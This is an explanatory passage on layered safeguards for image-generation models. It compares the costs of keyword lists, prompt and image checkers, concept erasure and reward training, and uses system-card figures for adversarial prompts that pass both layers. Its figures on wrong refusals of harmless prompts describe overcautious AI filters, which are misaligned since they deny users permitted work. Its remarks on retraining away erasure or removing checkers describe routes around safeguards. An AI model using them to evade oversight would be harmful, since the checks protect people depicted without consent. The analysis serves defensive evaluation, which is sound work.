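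One person can retrain a model and share the result with thousands, so the average user's skill matters less, and websites that host models are part of the defence. Black Forest Labs notes that Hugging Face and CivitAI, two popular sites for sharing models, are improving their moderation of LoRAs intended for making intimate pictures of people without their consent. Moderation makes retrained versions harder to find, though it doesn't make the erasure more durable.

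### What each measure costs

The table compares the costs of each measure, using published figures where they exist, from tests on different hardware:

| Measure | Extra time per picture | Preparation | Adding a concept | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | almost none | writing the list | seconds | some refusals |
| Prompt checker | 1 ms (Latent Guard) to 59 ms (GuardT2I) | training a classifier | a new list entry or more training | some refusals |
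| Image checker | one pass through a classifier | choosing concepts or training | a new concept vector or more training | some pictures withheld |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | about 50% more denoising | none | a longer description of unsafe content | altered pictures |
| Concept erasure | none | under 1 minute (UCE) to 21.8 hours (AdvUnlearn) | a new edit and new tests | altered pictures, especially of people |
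| Reward training | none | 12 GPU hours (ForceForget), 72 (SafeDiffusion-R1) | usually a new reward and more training | altered pictures |

The 50% for Safe Latent Diffusion is calculated from its formula, which needs three predictions per step instead of the two in ordinary guidance. On a large service, this would cost much more to run than a prompt checker. OpenAI's fastest current model takes about six seconds to make a picture, so even GuardT2I's 59-millisecond check would add about 1% to the wait, or nothing if it ran at the same time as the image model.

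Training takes little compute compared with anything that runs on every request. ForceForget's 12 GPU hours equal the time GuardT2I needs to check about 730,000 prompts, and a service that generates 4 billion images a week makes that many images in under two minutes. For an operator of that size, the compute needed for training is no reason to avoid changing the weights. The larger expense is testing the changed model for damage, which the operator has to repeat after every change.

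*InGuard* points out that services often check prompts with small language models to avoid delaying users, and that these models judge prompts less accurately. An image checker doesn't have to guess from the prompt what the picture will show, but if it runs only after denoising finishes, every rejected picture wastes a whole generation. *InGuard*'s detector reduces this waste by working partway through denoising.

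A classifier such as DiffGuard needs new examples to cover another concept, whereas Latent Guard needs only a new list entry. An edit to a downloadable model reaches only users who download the new version, and those who want the erased content have no reason to download it.

Wrong refusals are easier to notice than pictures made worse by erasure. On an ordinary service, DiffGuard would probably refuse more harmless prompts than unsafe ones, and some checkers refuse certain dialects more often. An operator can find these errors in its logs, and users can complain about them. Someone who gets a distorted face from an edited model may think the model is simply bad at faces. An operator that chooses erasure should therefore regularly compare pictures from the original and edited models.

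### How layers combine

As with DiffGuard and ShieldDiff, the benefit of combining any two layers depends on how much their failures overlap:

missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the first layer misses 5% and the second independently misses 10%, together they miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. If the second layer instead misses 40% of the requests that got past the first, together they miss 2%.

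OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, makes it possible to check this with real figures. OpenAI generated pictures from adversarial prompts in all its policy categories and had an AI grader judge each one ten times. It then measured how many of the forbidden pictures each layer would have stopped. The "thinking" mode uses reasoning and tools to plan a picture before drawing it:

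| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by the image layer | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Missed by the prompt layer | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Expected to pass both, if independent | 20 (2.9%) | 56 (12.0%) |
| Passed both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, about a third more pictures got past both layers than independence would predict, but the difference was only seven pictures, which chance could just about explain. In thinking mode, the layers' errors were almost independent, so they seem to have different weaknesses, and combining them helps about as much as expected from multiplying their miss rates.

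The true overlap could be larger because the grader is also an AI model. A picture that both layers and the grader misclassify as harmless doesn't appear in the table. Human reviewers could look for such pictures in a random sample of those the grader accepted.

The two modes also show why an operator can't measure each part separately and multiply the results. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, and 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. If the checkers had missed 3.9% of those pictures, as they did in standard mode, 0.26% of all the thinking model's pictures would have broken the rules and gone undetected. The actual share was 0.84%, almost the same as the 0.87% in standard mode.

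The checkers did worse in thinking mode probably because the model had already avoided the most obvious violations, leaving them more borderline pictures to judge. The same could happen with concept erasure or ShieldDiff. An image checker that catches 90% of nude pictures from an unmodified model may catch far fewer of those an edited model still produces, so the operator has to test the checker on the edited model's own pictures.

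An image checker based on NudeNet would be a particularly poor addition to ShieldDiff, which was trained against that detector, because it would probably miss many of the sexual images ShieldDiff still produces. A different image detector, or a prompt checker such as DiffGuard, would have a better chance of blocking them.

While layers multiply their misses at best, they nearly add up their wrong refusals. For two independent layers with false positive rates f₁ and f₂, the combined rate is

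1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂)

DiffGuard wrongly refused 3.9% of harmless prompts in one test, and Espresso wrongly blocked about 1% of ordinary pictures. Used together, they would stop about 4.9% of harmless requests. An operator can lower that rate by having DiffGuard refuse only clear cases and leave doubtful ones to Espresso, which checks the picture itself. Someone who runs a model at home can remove both checkers.
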